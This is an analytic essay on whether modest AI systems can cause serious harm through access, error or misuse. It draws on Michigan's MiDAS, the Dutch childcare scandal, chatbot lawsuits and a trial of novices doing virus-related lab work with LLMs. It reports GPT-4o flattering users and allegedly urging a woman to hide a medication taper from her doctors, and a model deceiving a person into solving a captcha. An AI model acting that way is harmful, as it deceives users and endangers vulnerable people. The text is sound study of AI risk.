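# Whether AI Systems Are Dangerous Without Superhuman Ability, and Whether What Can Harm Can Also Help

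## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, diagnosing a disease or writing a program. People have worried about where it might lead for about as long as the field has existed, and much of that worry concerns superintelligence, a future system that outperforms people at nearly everything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) laid out the usual argument for this worry before criticizing it. The argument is that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, that fulfilling those goals will probably leave a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, and that systems of that ability could take control of the future from people.

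Each of those steps concerns a machine more capable than any person. Someone who doubts all of them can still argue that AI is dangerous because far weaker systems can do damage. The common reply is that any system powerful enough to do such damage must also be useful, particularly for defense.

### Both arguments in steps

The warning concerns modest systems, meaning AI systems that are not better than skilled people across most tasks. A modest system may be unreliable, may be good at only one thing, or may be about as able as an ordinary person. The argument runs:

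1. How much damage a system can do depends on its access (the accounts, money, machines, decisions or human attention it can act on) as well as on its ability.
2. People are giving modest systems wide access, and some of those systems are within reach of people who want to do harm.
3. Modest systems fail often enough, or perform well enough at particular dangerous tasks, for that access to matter.
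4. Existing safeguards will not stop every failure, or every misuse (harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to bring about), before the damage becomes serious.
5. Conclusion: AI systems can cause serious harm without being better than people across most tasks.

The answer is the dual-use reply. An ability is dual-use if it serves harmful and beneficial ends alike.

1. A technology that can cause serious harm must have powerful abilities.
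2. Powerful abilities are dual-use.
3. The beneficial uses include protection against the harmful ones.
4. Conclusion: a technology able to cause serious harm must also be able to bring large benefits, including protection.

The two arguments conflict over the reply's opening premise. If damage can come from access, a harmful system need not be powerful in any sense that makes it helpful. A faulty program that controls a bank's accounts, for example, can lose a fortune and have no use. The premise about dual use has better support. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels for grading AI systems, Meredith Ringel Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) mention deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry as potentially dangerous capabilities, and judge that most such skills also have socially valuable applications. But "most" is weaker than the reply's "must". The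 reply's conclusion also concerns only what a technology can do. Anyone who infers from it that the danger is acceptable also has to claim that the benefits will arrive in time, reach the people at risk and be large enough.

Skeptics sometimes make the same link between harm and help, but they argue from AI's limits. getAbstract, a book-summary service, summarizes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis as arguing that current AI lacks the scope to be either a threat or a great boon. That pairing makes sense if the threat is a robot uprising, but it fits less well with what Marcus wrote elsewhere.

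### Marcus on power and access

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in March 2023, Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, separated the danger of AI from the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. He coined the term "MAI risk" for the danger from mediocre AI, meaning systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. By deployment he meant both the number of people using the software and the access it has to the world. He still regarded large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, so his alarm did not depend on believing that superintelligence was close.

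His main argument was that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. An idiot with the nuclear codes, for example, could in principle destroy the world. As evidence that access was growing, he cited Adept.AI, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software tool. He also cited OpenAI's observation that a model could trick a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out. He argued that language models did little harm while they were a laboratory curiosity, but that criminals had since heard of them and developers were connecting them to the outside world.

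"Power" has two meanings here. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical chapter on AI, distinguishes "power to", which on a broad reading is just ability, from "power over", the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The nuclear codes give their holder the power to launch, and the captcha trick was a small case of power over a person. Access can give a system both kinds of power without making it more intelligent.

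Marcus had been making this argument for years. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014), an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, he answered warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk by saying that superintelligent machines were unlikely to arrive soon, but that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of control. In a passage reproduced by OODA Loop, a security news site, he wrote that a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage "if it is sufficiently empowered". His example was the stock market flash crash, in which minor bugs wiped out hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. He then imagined "nearly perfect" software driving cars, where a bug would do more harm than an error in a grocery list. In a later interview, Marcus extended the point to decisions about who goes to jail and who gets a job. He thought it was risky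 and probably foolish to entrust these to what is "basically a glorified calculator".

The 2014 argument needed no criminals and not even particularly bad software, and it is easy to write down. Let *r* be a system's reliability, the share of attempts at a task in which it succeeds; let *n* be the number of attempts and *d* the average damage when one fails. The expected damage from error is

*n* × (1 − *r*) × *d*.

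A system's ability mainly affects *r*, while its access sets *n* and *d*. A system that fails once in a million actions and takes ten million actions a day fails ten times a day. How much those failures matter depends on whether it is sorting photographs or trading shares. A better system lowers 1 − *r*, but its owners may then trust it with more, and the total harm can rise.

The 2023 essay adds the risk of misuse, which grows as systems become more reliable, because a fraudster wants a system that succeeds. Morris and colleagues make a similar point. They expect an expert-level general system to reduce the risk of wrongly executed tasks, and they expect the risks from less capable systems to stem more from human actions. Mediocrity and misuse are therefore separate reasons for concern, and evidence for one does not support the other.

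Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), stresses that human cognitive abilities, working within an inherited culture and technology, are what let people transform the world. Grace gives more weight to the inheritance. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in the present-day United States who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob draws on other people's discoveries and on the role his society allows him. An AI system's power would likewise depend on what people let it do, which supports Marcus's claim. This is also somewhat reassuring, because people can refuse. But a capable system can sometimes gain access without permission, for instance by breaking into computers and using an account nobody gave it. Marcus's claim is therefore strongest for systems that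 cannot do that.

### A dangerous specialist and a human-level generalist

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, gives a different version of the warning, in which a model is dangerous because it is highly skilled in a harmful area. The essay says that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological capabilities, and it makes the same point about cyberattacks and about helping non-experts build a dirty bomb. AI progress so far has been jagged, with models better than people in some areas and much worse in others. The essay predicts that if this continues, the first society-wide dangers will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

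The danger in that sentence comes from a superhuman ability, though a narrow one. The essay therefore supports the claim that AI can be dangerous without being *generally* superhuman, but leaves open whether a system that is superhuman at nothing can be dangerous. Elsewhere it sets a lower requirement, holding that narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough. Its examples of harm already visible come from general-purpose language models, not specialized ones. They include lost work for translators and the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which it tentatively links to several suicides. It also concedes that loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped or corrected, requires AGI. Marcus would probably not concede this. His 2023 essay calls control "the real issue", and he thought people had little control over the systems of that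 time.

Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, defended a version of the claim about general AI, by which she meant a system able to do most tasks humans can. She thought an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, was relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if she had known that no explosion could happen. Some of her reasons apply to systems at human level. Such a system, connected to the internet, could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, and ordinary computer viruses are already hard to eradicate. It could also do what its designers literally asked for instead of what they wanted. Her other reasons depend on systems surpassing humans in important respects, which she expected commercial and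 scientific incentives to bring about with or without an explosion.

Grace offers the natural counterargument on this point. She observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, did not drastically shorten it. One more mind of roughly human ability adds roughly one person's work. She concludes that systems around human level would probably not destroy the world immediately. Her argument counts against sudden ruin caused by a few such systems, but not against slower damage or damage by very many copies.

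### Superhuman at what

Calling a system "superhuman" means little without naming a task and a group of people to compare it with. Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance on a task against that of adults who have the relevant skill. In a test of English writing, for example, they count only people fluent in English. They grade generality separately, so a narrow system, one built for or good at a single domain, can reach the top performance grade while failing at everything else.

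| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
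| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The grades are less precise than they look. Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, one step below superhuman, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), using nearly the same scale, rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Human performance also improves as people get better tools. Grace gives the example of an autonomous art-making system that would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but might be barely faster than an artist with an image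 generator in late 2022.

The right-hand column is out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, which by its definition needs median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The recent feats it lists include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. It also lists the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with draft repairs. Its source for the proof and the kernel flaws is OpenAI, which developed the models involved.

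Feats of this kind show what a system can do at its best, often at great expense, but not how reliably it succeeds. Long tasks require high reliability at each step. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, defines AGI partly by its ability to handle complex projects lasting months.

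The newest models are therefore hard to use as evidence for a claim about modest systems. By the definition above they may still qualify as modest, since they do not beat skilled people across most tasks. But if one of them breaks into a network by finding flaws that no human team had found, the incident supports Transformer's argument about a dangerous specialty and adds little support for Marcus's argument about mediocrity. Each incident should be judged by which ability made it possible and whether a weaker system with the same access would have managed it. The answer may also change as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so that a billion-dollar run would cost about a quarter of a million dollars six years later. If recent trends hold, abilities now confined to a few laboratories will spread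 widely even if the best systems stop improving.

### How much harm

People on the two sides often have different sizes of harm in mind. Serious harm means deaths, ruined lives or very large financial losses in a society that otherwise keeps functioning. The flash crashes are in this category. A catastrophe kills people in very large numbers or breaks the institutions a society depends on, but leaves survivors who can rebuild, while extinction leaves no survivors.

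The harms Marcus describes reach the middle of this range. He sketched how terrorism and propaganda assisted by language models might lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid-19, in which very many people could die without humanity being wiped out. He put no serious number on this and said the 1% he had floated on Twitter was a thought experiment. Krakovna and Grace are discussing existential risk, which includes extinction and comparably permanent losses, so a reader can accept Marcus's conclusion and still reject theirs.

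Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put a 12% chance on dangerous AI capabilities producing a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This figure is a collective judgment about catastrophe, so it does not give a probability of extinction or show that modest systems would be the cause. The size of the harm also matters to the dual-use reply, because a new medicine might outweigh many costly software failures, but no benefit can compensate people who no longer exist.

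### Three routes

Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, divide the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment (roughly, systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. For modest systems, a simpler division by how the harm comes about is enough, and misalignment can contribute to more than one category. Harm comes from error when people rely on a system for something important and it gets it wrong. Harm comes from misuse when a system helps a person who intends damage. The system may be no better than a human accomplice but far cheaper to employ, as Nicholas Carlini argues about phishing and surveillance in *machines of ruthless efficiency*. Harm comes from many systems together when programs that are tolerable individually act at once, or on one another, and cause damage that none of them could have caused alone.

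## Harm from unreliable systems that are widely trusted

Harm from error builds up in steps. A system gets some share of its cases wrong. Its owners run it on a very large number of cases and give its output authority, or the people using it simply believe it. The mistakes then do their damage before anyone notices them. The simple formula for expected damage, *n* × (1 − *r*) × *d*, leaves out that last step, because it treats every failure as harmful. In practice a clerk, a customer or a second program catches many failures. If *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, then

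expected harm = *n* × (1 − *r*) × *d* × *u*,

or uses × error rate × harm per error × share not caught in time.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to process a million claims a year. The program gets 2% of them wrong, staff catch 90% of the errors before any letter goes out, and each error they miss costs a family $5,000. The yearly harm is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $10 million. The agency then buys a better program that gets only 1% of claims wrong. Because it trusts the new program, it lets most of the checkers go, and the remaining staff catch only 20% of the errors. The yearly harm rises to 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $40 million, four times the earlier figure even though the new program makes half as many errors.

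The terms also affect one another, since slow detection raises *d* as well as *u*. A family whose payment is wrongly stopped may owe a late fee if the agency restores it within a week, but may have lost their home if the mistake goes uncorrected for two years.

"Error rate" can also mean either the share of all claims a program gets wrong or the share of its accusations that are wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a program flags all of those and 5% of the honest ones. It misjudges about 5% of all claims. But it makes 4,950 false accusations and 1,000 true ones, so about 83% of its accusations are wrong. Anyone reading that a fraud detector was "93% wrong" needs to know which rate that is.

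### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million program that checked claims for unemployment benefits and looked for fraud. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

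Until August 2015 the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings that no person reviewed, some of them on claims dating back to 2007. Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that some data was lost or corrupted when the agency moved its files from a 30-year-old mainframe. They also suggest that MiDAS could not read some documents that claimants had faxed in, because the scanning software was not fully connected to it. As a result, the agency accused people of fraud when it already had the papers that cleared them. One landscaping worker had correctly reported that he quit his job, and at his hearing the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. Officials would neither confirm nor deny a data problem.

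Counts of the people affected differ, partly because they cover different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93% of those to be wrong. That percentage applies only to the reviewed accusations and doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong about claims in general. By early 2017 the agency had acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations among the fully automated cases and was still reviewing about 28,000 more cases in which staff had played some part. Carr puts the total number of people wrongly accused at roughly 40,000.

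The agency demanded penalties of four times the disputed sum, and it garnished wages and seized tax refunds. Some of the accused lost their homes, went bankrupt or faced criminal charges.

The agency had an early warning on April 29, 2014, when an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding and attributed it to a glitch in MiDAS. It went on issuing automated findings for another 15 months. If the 20,000 false accusations came at an even rate, about 30 a day, nearly 14,000 of them came after that ruling. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs, who had waited almost nine years.

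The software caused the false findings and was much of the reason there were so many. Steve Gray, a professor who had complained about the system to the US Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that it produced far more fraud determinations per case than staff had. It could send one claimant five or six notices and then a fraud finding for each.

The agency was responsible for most of what followed. It chose to run the program without review and kept doing so after judges objected. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Gray later became the agency's director and told Bridge Michigan that the state's low rate of benefit payments "was baked into the system". The system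 arrived two years after the governor signed laws restricting eligibility.

The 28,000 cases that involved staff are the closest thing to a control group. Their error rate was lower than that of the automated cases but still significant. Human involvement may therefore have prevented some false accusations, although staff may also have received easier cases. In terms of the formula, the program produced the errors, while the agency pushed *u* close to one and set a very high *d*. Because these factors multiply, the harm can't be meaningfully split into percentages between the program and the agency.

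### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the software had much less authority, but families suffered at least as badly. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how the tax service wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The benefit was risky for families because the state paid in advance and checked later, often long after the money had gone to the nursery.

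From April 2013 to November 2019, Dutch tax authorities used a program called the risk classification model to score new applications for childcare and rent benefits, and changes to existing ones. Each month it passed those with the highest scores to officials, who examined the applicants' papers. The model did not decide whether anyone kept a benefit, but it selected cases partly by nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged that use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Of the 1,000 highest risk scores, 82.3% belonged to households with incomes under €20,000, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

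Detection was slow here too. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. That July, the tax service told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare claimants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that the service's statements had been wrong or incomplete. The office stopped using the model for good in July 2020, and the state began compensating parents that year. For one mother interviewed by Heikkilä, a reporter for Politico, the affair lasted nine years.

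*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, examined part of the model's role in the scandal. Two professors checked its design and results. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefits, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The state later recognized about 5,500 of the roughly 80,000 people involved as victims. Officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, so most victims probably got into trouble without the model selecting their applications.

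The investigators then compared 600 childcare files that the model had picked with 600 that officials had picked because the benefit was large. Excluding files chosen because the parent was already a recognized victim, 146 of 500 files in the model's group belonged to recognized victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. Staff had treated the two groups much alike, and in some respects equally badly. The law required officials to send a reminder letter before stopping a benefit for missing information. But among parents who had not fully answered a first letter, only 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other received a reminder.

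This is good evidence that harsh treatment did not depend on the model, but it does not show that the model did no harm. The investigators drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, from benefits stopped to benefits raised, so the sample cannot show whether parents selected by the model had their benefits cut more often. They also did not judge whether the model was right to select anyone. Staff marked 233 of the 600 parents selected by the model for automatic checks on every future change, compared with 186 of the other 600. The benefits office was also investigating its own conduct.

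A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 spread the blame across the government, members of parliament and the press, while Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) describes algorithms as having played a key part. The two accounts are compatible because the model steered officials toward poor and foreign families, and the officials and the law they applied then caused the ruin. The Dutch case also weakens the argument for human oversight, a popular remedy, since a person reviewed every case the model selected. Laws that call for human oversight of high-risk uses of AI will achieve little if the reviewers work under the same harsh rules and suspicion.

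### Chatbots and people in distress

A chatbot has its user's attention but no power to stop their benefits. Its mistakes become dangerous when the user believes them, often in private, where nobody else can catch them. One such mistake is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Sycophancy does little harm when someone asks about a recipe, but it may confirm a delusion or encourage a dangerous plan. Critics considered OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly agreeable, and the company removed it from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

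Many vulnerable people use AI systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

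The 0.15% does not measure harm caused by the chatbot. Some people in any population this size are thinking about suicide, and many of them would have been even if they had never used ChatGPT. The conversation may have helped some of them. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives, which matter a great deal when counting something rare. Estimating harm would require a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot. In the formula, the 0.15% helps estimate *n*, the number of risky occasions, but not the other terms.

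OpenAI's automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving the way the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians counted 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of their ratings, which leaves some doubt about what a correct answer is. Even a low failure rate would affect many people, though. If the chatbot mishandled conversations with a hypothetical 1% of those 1.2 million people, it would fail 12,000 people a week.

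The lawsuits describe individual cases in detail. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on October 14 eight more states sued, each in its own courts. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent.

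One case filed later that month closely fits the error mechanism. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned a taper of her seizure medicine over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the *New York Times* reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. If the account is right, there were many chances to catch the error, but the only other party to the conversation was the system that had made it. Her neurologist told the *Times* that he would not have considered reducing the drug.

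OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent attention. In an earlier case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The courts have so far settled little about causation. In April 2026 a federal judge let one suit over a murder-suicide continue, but he ruled only that it could run alongside a related state case (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In early December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations. Even several verdicts against OpenAI would establish harm to particular people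 without showing how common such harm is. The evidence for now is a plausible mechanism and a set of serious but contested cases, which is weaker than the admitted false accusations in Michigan.

### Individuals or humanity

One objection is that errors like these, though real, do not threaten humanity. Limited machines fail when people use them outside what they are good at. A diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover, or a self-driving car may crash in a situation its designers did not foresee. On this view, such accidents harm the patient or the passengers, but no number of them adds up to the end of humanity. The remedy would be ordinary engineering, including programs that detect when a case is beyond them and warn the user.

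People who make this objection can readily accept one exception: a limited machine in charge of weapons of mass destruction. The Strategic Defense Initiative, proposed under President Reagan in 1983, would have fired on Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, too quickly for any person to approve. Many computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to hold back a response. Here *d* is so large that a single uncaught error could be catastrophic. This is the same case as Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes, and few people would argue for giving a program that kind of access.

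A more general answer to the objection is that errors can be correlated, meaning that they happen together rather than being scattered among many people at different times. When thousands of organizations rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a program that has a 1% chance of mishandling a new disease. If the programs fail independently, about ten hospitals will get it wrong, and the chance of a hundred doing so is negligible. If all of them use the same model and it treats the disease the same way everywhere, there is a 99% chance that no hospital fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but only in the second can enough hospitals fail at once to overwhelm a health service.

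Most real situations fall between these two. For *N* systems that each fail with probability *p*, with a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*].

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% failure rate. The standard deviation of the number of failures, or the typical spread around the average, is about 3 if the failures are independent and about 32 if they have a correlation of 0.1.

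Correlated errors also make checking less effective. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same errors, and up to 10% get through. An office that uses the same chatbot to draft and check its decisions may have hardly any check on them.

MiDAS shows how errors can be correlated within a single agency. A faulty data transfer produced the same kind of mistake on file after file, whereas tired caseworkers would have made a variety of mistakes. Shared errors are also easier to recognize as a pattern, and one repair can fix every copy. OpenAI, for example, could remove GPT-4o from its whole consumer app in a day. But someone has to act on the pattern, and in Michigan judges saw it more than a year before the agency stopped.

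Correlated errors won't necessarily stay small and scattered, and they make a catastrophe more plausible if hospitals, banks or power companies come to depend on the same few models. To cause extinction, a shared error would also have to reach something capable of killing nearly everyone, and the objection remains strong on that point.

### Compared with human error

Another objection is that these numbers lack a baseline. People make mistakes too, and a program that errs in 2% of cases is an improvement if it replaces clerks who erred in 5%. Both benefit scandals partly support this objection. Michigan's staff-assisted cases also had a significant error rate. Dutch officials themselves cut the benefits, and they treated parents about as harshly when they had chosen the files without the model. AI assistance has also reduced human error in some trials.

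Comparing software with human clerks is right, but the comparison has to cover every part of the formula. A careless clerk handles a limited number of files, while MiDAS could work back through six years of old claims. Clerks are also more likely to make different mistakes from one another, so one might notice another's. A program could therefore be more accurate than every clerk and still do more damage, as happened at the invented agency with the better software. The comparison can also favor the program, for instance when it replaces officials who all follow the same bad rule, or when its records let a court find every affected person.

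The baseline is harder to choose for chatbots. Wan had a neurologist who would have advised against the plan, so the chatbot compares badly in her case. Someone else writing to ChatGPT late at night may have no doctor to call, and might otherwise turn to a friend, a search engine or nobody.

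## Harm from systems that help people do damage

Misuse, unlike an error, starts with a person who wants to do harm. The question is therefore how much more that person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available to them. This difference is called the system's uplift.

A tool can greatly increase people's ability to do damage without being better than a trained expert. Few people are experts in dangerous subjects, most of them have no wish to hurt anyone, and those who do have limited time. A tool that does their work passably for anyone who asks enables more people to do damage, and each attempt takes fewer resources.

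### A small model of uplift

Let *M* be the number of people who want to cause a certain kind of harm in a given year, *s* the share of them able to make a serious attempt, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is

*M* × *s* × *p*.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people have the motive to attack, 1% of them are able to try, and 5% of attempts succeed. If each able person tries once a year, there will be five successful attacks a year. Everyone then gets a tool that doesn't help the 100 people who already had the skill, but lets another 900 make an attempt each year. The newcomers succeed only 2% of the time, but they add 18 successful attacks, for a total of 23. The harm more than quadruples, although no attacker is better than the experts were before.

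The formula assumes each person makes one attempt, but cheaper attempts also raise the total by letting each person make more of them. Suppose a fraudster has $10,000, each attempt costs $1,000 and 1% of attempts succeed. He can make ten attempts, with an expected 0.1 successes. If a program cuts the cost to $10 per attempt but succeeds only 0.3% of the time, he can make 1,000 attempts, with an expected three successes. He is much better off using the program, even though it is worse at fraud than he is. A failed attempt costs him only $10, whereas each failure of Michigan's fraud software harmed a family.

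Many kinds of damage take several steps, and the hardest step matters most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has five steps, and that a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the fifth. Of 1,000 novices, about 62 get through the first four steps, and the expected number who finish is 0.06. If a tool raises the chance on each of the first four steps to 90%, about 656 novices reach the last step, but the expected number who finish is still only 0.66. If the tool made the first four steps certain, the expected number would be one.

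That is still a tenfold increase, but only because the example treats the steps as independent. In practice, the rare person who can do the fifth step may be a trained technician who could already do the other four, and then the tool adds almost nothing. A system can therefore help a lot with most steps of a task but add little to people's ability to complete it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

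Biology is the usual example of this danger. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether the models help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined that question with a randomized controlled trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was funded by Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, which advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

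The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half were from biological fields, and most were undergraduates. A random draw put 76 of them in a control group that could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, YouTube and read-only forums, but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the draw.

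The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organizers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of about one person is no evidence that the models made the tasks harder.

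Numbers this small also make a real benefit hard to detect. At the low completion rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result cannot rule out an effect of that size. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices would finish with language models and 12% without. The trial's result is strong evidence against the 27% prediction.

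The language-model group did better on most of the more detailed measures. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They then pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that someone with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without them. Given the analysis's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62, well over a doubling (the 95% credible interval). The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the three central tasks as a sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval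 from 0.69 to 2.35.

As in the invented project, the hardest steps kept the total low. Over half of each group learned to grow cells, but far fewer people completed the DNA assembly and virus production tasks. In the DNA work, model users requested supplies sooner than the control group but were right about as often, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the difficulty was also manual and visual. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

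The main reason not to rely on this result now is that the models are old. The trial began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues say that newer biology-specific systems make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. If wrong sequences partly held people back, correcting them could raise the completion rate much more than further help with growing cells would. People are also gaining experience with these systems.

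Other features of the trial make causing harm look easier than it is. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The trial also offers no evidence about the malicious expert in Transformer's essay, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude

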